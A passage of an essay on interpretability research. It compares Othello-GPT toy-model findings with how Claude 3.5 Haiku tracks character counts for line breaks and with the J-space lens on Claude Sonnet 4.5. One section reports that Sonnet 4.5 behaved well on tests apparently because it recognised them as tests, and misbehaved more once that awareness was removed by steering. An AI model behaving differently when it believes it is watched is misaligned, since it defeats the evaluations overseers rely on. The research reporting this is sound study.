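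*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection, that a field can't pursue understanding and a measurable target together because the target replaces understanding as the goal. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the pragmatic approach and Leo Gao's "ambitious" approach each have part of the answer. Gao still wants to understand networks fully, from the bottom up.

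These arguments defend basic science, and would apply equally to basic science on large models. A better argument for toy models is that researchers know the right answer, so Karvonen and colleagues could measure how much of the Othello board sparse autoencoders miss. Nobody can do the same for a model reading ordinary text. This supports using toy models to measure how often a method fails, but it doesn't show that the method will fail equally often on a larger model.

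### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Some of the best evidence from a production model concerns the mundane task of predicting where lines end in text with a maximum line width, such as emails and source code. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes Haiku as Anthropic's "lightweight production model".

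In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42 characters so far. The next word should be "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", it should stay on the same line. This requires the line width, the number of characters used so far and the length of the next word. The model receives only tokens, which vary in length, so it has to keep count of the characters.

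Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku had adapted to every width by the third line.

A linear probe after one of the first layers predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, which is excellent by the standards of the Llama-2 probes for places and dates. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, they found that the averages lie along a twisting curve rather than a single direction. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. In a sparse dictionary of features, ten features cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65.

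The model uses this curve. In the example above, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count. This swap, made within the six dimensions at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model started a new line. Deleting the six dimensions increased the loss substantially only where the next token should have been a line break.

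#### What the curve is for

A curve makes it easy for an attention head to compare two counts by taking the inner product of their vectors. The current position holds the number of characters so far, i, and the previous line break holds the line width, k. If the model stored both numbers along single directions, the inner product would be proportional to

i × k

This gets larger whenever either number does, so it can't single out the end of a line.

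Now suppose, as a simplification, that the model places both numbers on a circle, with i at the angle i·α and k at the angle k·α. A head can turn the first vector by a fixed angle ε·α before comparing them. The inner product is then

cos((k − i − ε)·α)

which is largest when k − i = ε, that is, when exactly ε characters remain. The same head works for every line width, provided that all the counts fit within one turn of the circle.

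Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. In the residual stream, the probe directions for character counts and line widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In the space where one of these heads compares them, the direction for each count has a similarity close to 1 with the direction for a slightly larger width. Several heads have different offsets between count and width, so each is most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line. Together they give a precise estimate of the room left.

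The curve also lets the model avoid very long vectors. If 150 counts lay along a single ray, they would either be too close together to tell apart or spread over a huge range of vector lengths.

The last step fits the linear account more closely. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces with little curvature. A weighted sum can therefore approximate the characters remaining minus the word's length, and its sign shows whether the word fits. Gurnee and colleagues found that such a rule had an AUC of 0.91 on real text, meaning it ranked a random place where a line should end above a random place where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

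#### Did Othello-GPT predict this?

Othello-GPT gave researchers a reason to expect that a linear probe could read a quantity that a transformer needs for its predictions, and the probe for the character count fits that expectation. But it gave them no reason to expect the count to lie on a curve, because an Othello square has only three states rather than a long range of values. The circles that Engels and colleagues found for days of the week were a much closer precedent.

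A different toy model did help explain the curve. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve like the one in Haiku. This suggests that ripples appear whenever a model packs many ordered values into a few dimensions and keeps neighbouring values similar. The simulation is Nanda's other kind of toy model, built to answer one specific question about a larger model.

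Starting from the model's internals, as Nanda had done with a single neuron in Othello-GPT, also turned out to matter. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and edits without looking at the model's features, and made little progress. They later realised that they had trained their probes on the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They made this mistake even though linear probes for black and white had failed in Othello for a similar reason. They found the right quantities by tracing which features influenced the prediction.

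The mechanism is new, although the two models gather information in loosely similar ways. In Othello-GPT, several first-layer heads each collect some of the earlier moves. In Haiku, five first-layer heads each contribute a nearly straight piece of the count, and these pieces add up to the curve. The five heads' combined output predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads over the first two layers reach 0.97. This similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because most transformers probably divide work among heads in some such way.

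The count is also a running state that changes with every token and restarts on each new line, so it resembles an Othello board more than Lima's latitude does. It fits Nanda's expectation about capacity, since it takes few dimensions and helps with a common kind of text. But it is a single number, which is much easier to keep up to date than the state of 64 squares.

### Words that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ready to say

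In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and others at Anthropic proposed a way to find directions in a language model without choosing labels by hand. They used each token in the model's vocabulary as a label and looked for a direction that corresponds to it.

Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures what happens to a model's later output after a tiny change to its residual stream. For each layer, it works as follows:

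1. Take the vector h at some position t in a text, and the final-layer vector at the same or a later position t′.
2. Calculate how much each number in the final vector would change if one slightly changed each number in h. This table of derivatives is the Jacobian, ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t).
3. Average the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a single matrix J.
4. Multiply J by the matrix W that turns final vectors into scores for tokens.

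Each row of WJ is a direction for one token. An activation that extends far along the direction for "fake" tends to make the model more likely to output "fake" now or later. Averaging over many texts is meant to keep a direction's general meaning and remove what is specific to one context. *J-space* is the researchers' name for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions.

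In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "halfway" and "done" when the model counts to five. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they show the model's next word.

#### Swapping Spanish for French

In one edit, the researchers also swapped the strengths of the directions for two words and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe what happened when the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in. It gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked for the word for "hello" in that language, and the franc instead of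 the peseta when asked for the country's currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

This resembles flipping a disc in Othello-GPT, because one linear edit changes several later answers, and they all fit the edited fact. The difference is that this edit doesn't change the language in which the model continues the text. The part of the model that writes the continuation must get the language from somewhere else, so editing the direction for a word doesn't replace everything the model knows about the language.

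Some of these edits could have a simpler explanation, though Nanda finds it unlikely in his part of the commentary. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general direction for "French things" with one for "capital city", without identifying France as a separate step. Editing "France" would then work only because it overlaps with "Paris". If that were so, swapping the intermediate answer should work about as well as swapping the final one, but in the middle layers it changes the output much more.

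Dehaene and colleagues report that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. It can hold about 25 active words at a time, but many are redundant, and later analyses suggest they represent about six separate ideas. The character count normally enters the J-space only when a task explicitly calls for it, so the lens can miss a variable that a linear probe reads almost perfectly and the model uses all the time. The lens also misses most concepts that take more than one token to write, and the Anthropic researchers call it an imperfect tool.

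#### What Othello-GPT contributed

Nanda's commentary is the most direct link to the Othello work. He argues that a model that solves a problem in several steps has to store the intermediate results, and that later layers can get them from the residual stream. He then says that "by the linear representation hypothesis", these results should be directions, and supports this step with links to his own Othello paper and to Elhage and colleagues.

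Othello-GPT was therefore one of the reasons to expect something like the J-space. Nanda says he already suspected such a space existed, but he wrote this after seeing the results, so it is less than a prediction, though more than agreement after the fact. He is surprised that the directions for intermediate results line up with the words a model might say, and Othello-GPT provides no evidence about whether they should.

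### Edits without a known right answer

The DeepMind team's main example of useful interpretability is another linear edit to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it detected that they were tests. When an Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

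This edit used the same method as Nanda and colleagues' edit to Othello-GPT, which also added a fixed vector to the residual stream, but nothing in the DeepMind post suggests that the Othello result led to it. Its effect is also harder to interpret. After an edit to Othello-GPT, the rules of the game determine exactly which moves should be legal, but there is no comparable standard for how often Sonnet 4.5 should misbehave once it no longer suspects a test. The DeepMind team calls this a core difficulty, since a change in behaviour might be a side effect of the edit.

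Developers have also reported using linear probes as classifiers to monitor their deployed models. For this purpose, a probe only needs to be accurate and take little compute to run, even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads.

### Who can check the results

Outsiders can't train a probe on Claude because they can't see its activations. Anthropic is the only source for the R² of 0.985, the six dimensions and the AUC of 0.91 for Haiku, as well as the J-space measurements and the 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the J-space paper with its researchers while it was still changing, and some of their questions led to new analyses, which Anthropic ran itself.

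Outsiders can test whether these findings hold in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-wrapping task on several open models. It found features that, as in Haiku, respond most strongly at a particular position in the line of text. If the character count were represented linearly, their responses would rise or fall steadily. It also found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing differences between Othello-GPT and language models to their size.

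The J-space has had a stronger test. Nanda, who works for a competitor of Anthropic, reports in his commentary that he reproduced the core claims about it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is not convinced that all the finer details are right or will hold for other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduced a small example on an open model. These replications support the claim that language models in general have such a space, but they can't confirm the measurements for Claude.

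Access to closed models helps researchers make discoveries as well as check them. The DeepMind team attributes part of the success of Lindsey's group to its being among the first to study the internals of new frontier models. Researchers outside the large developers can't do this, but they are no longer limited to toy models. Qwen 3.6 27B has about 1,000 times as many parameters as Othello-GPT, and anyone with enough computing power can probe and edit it.
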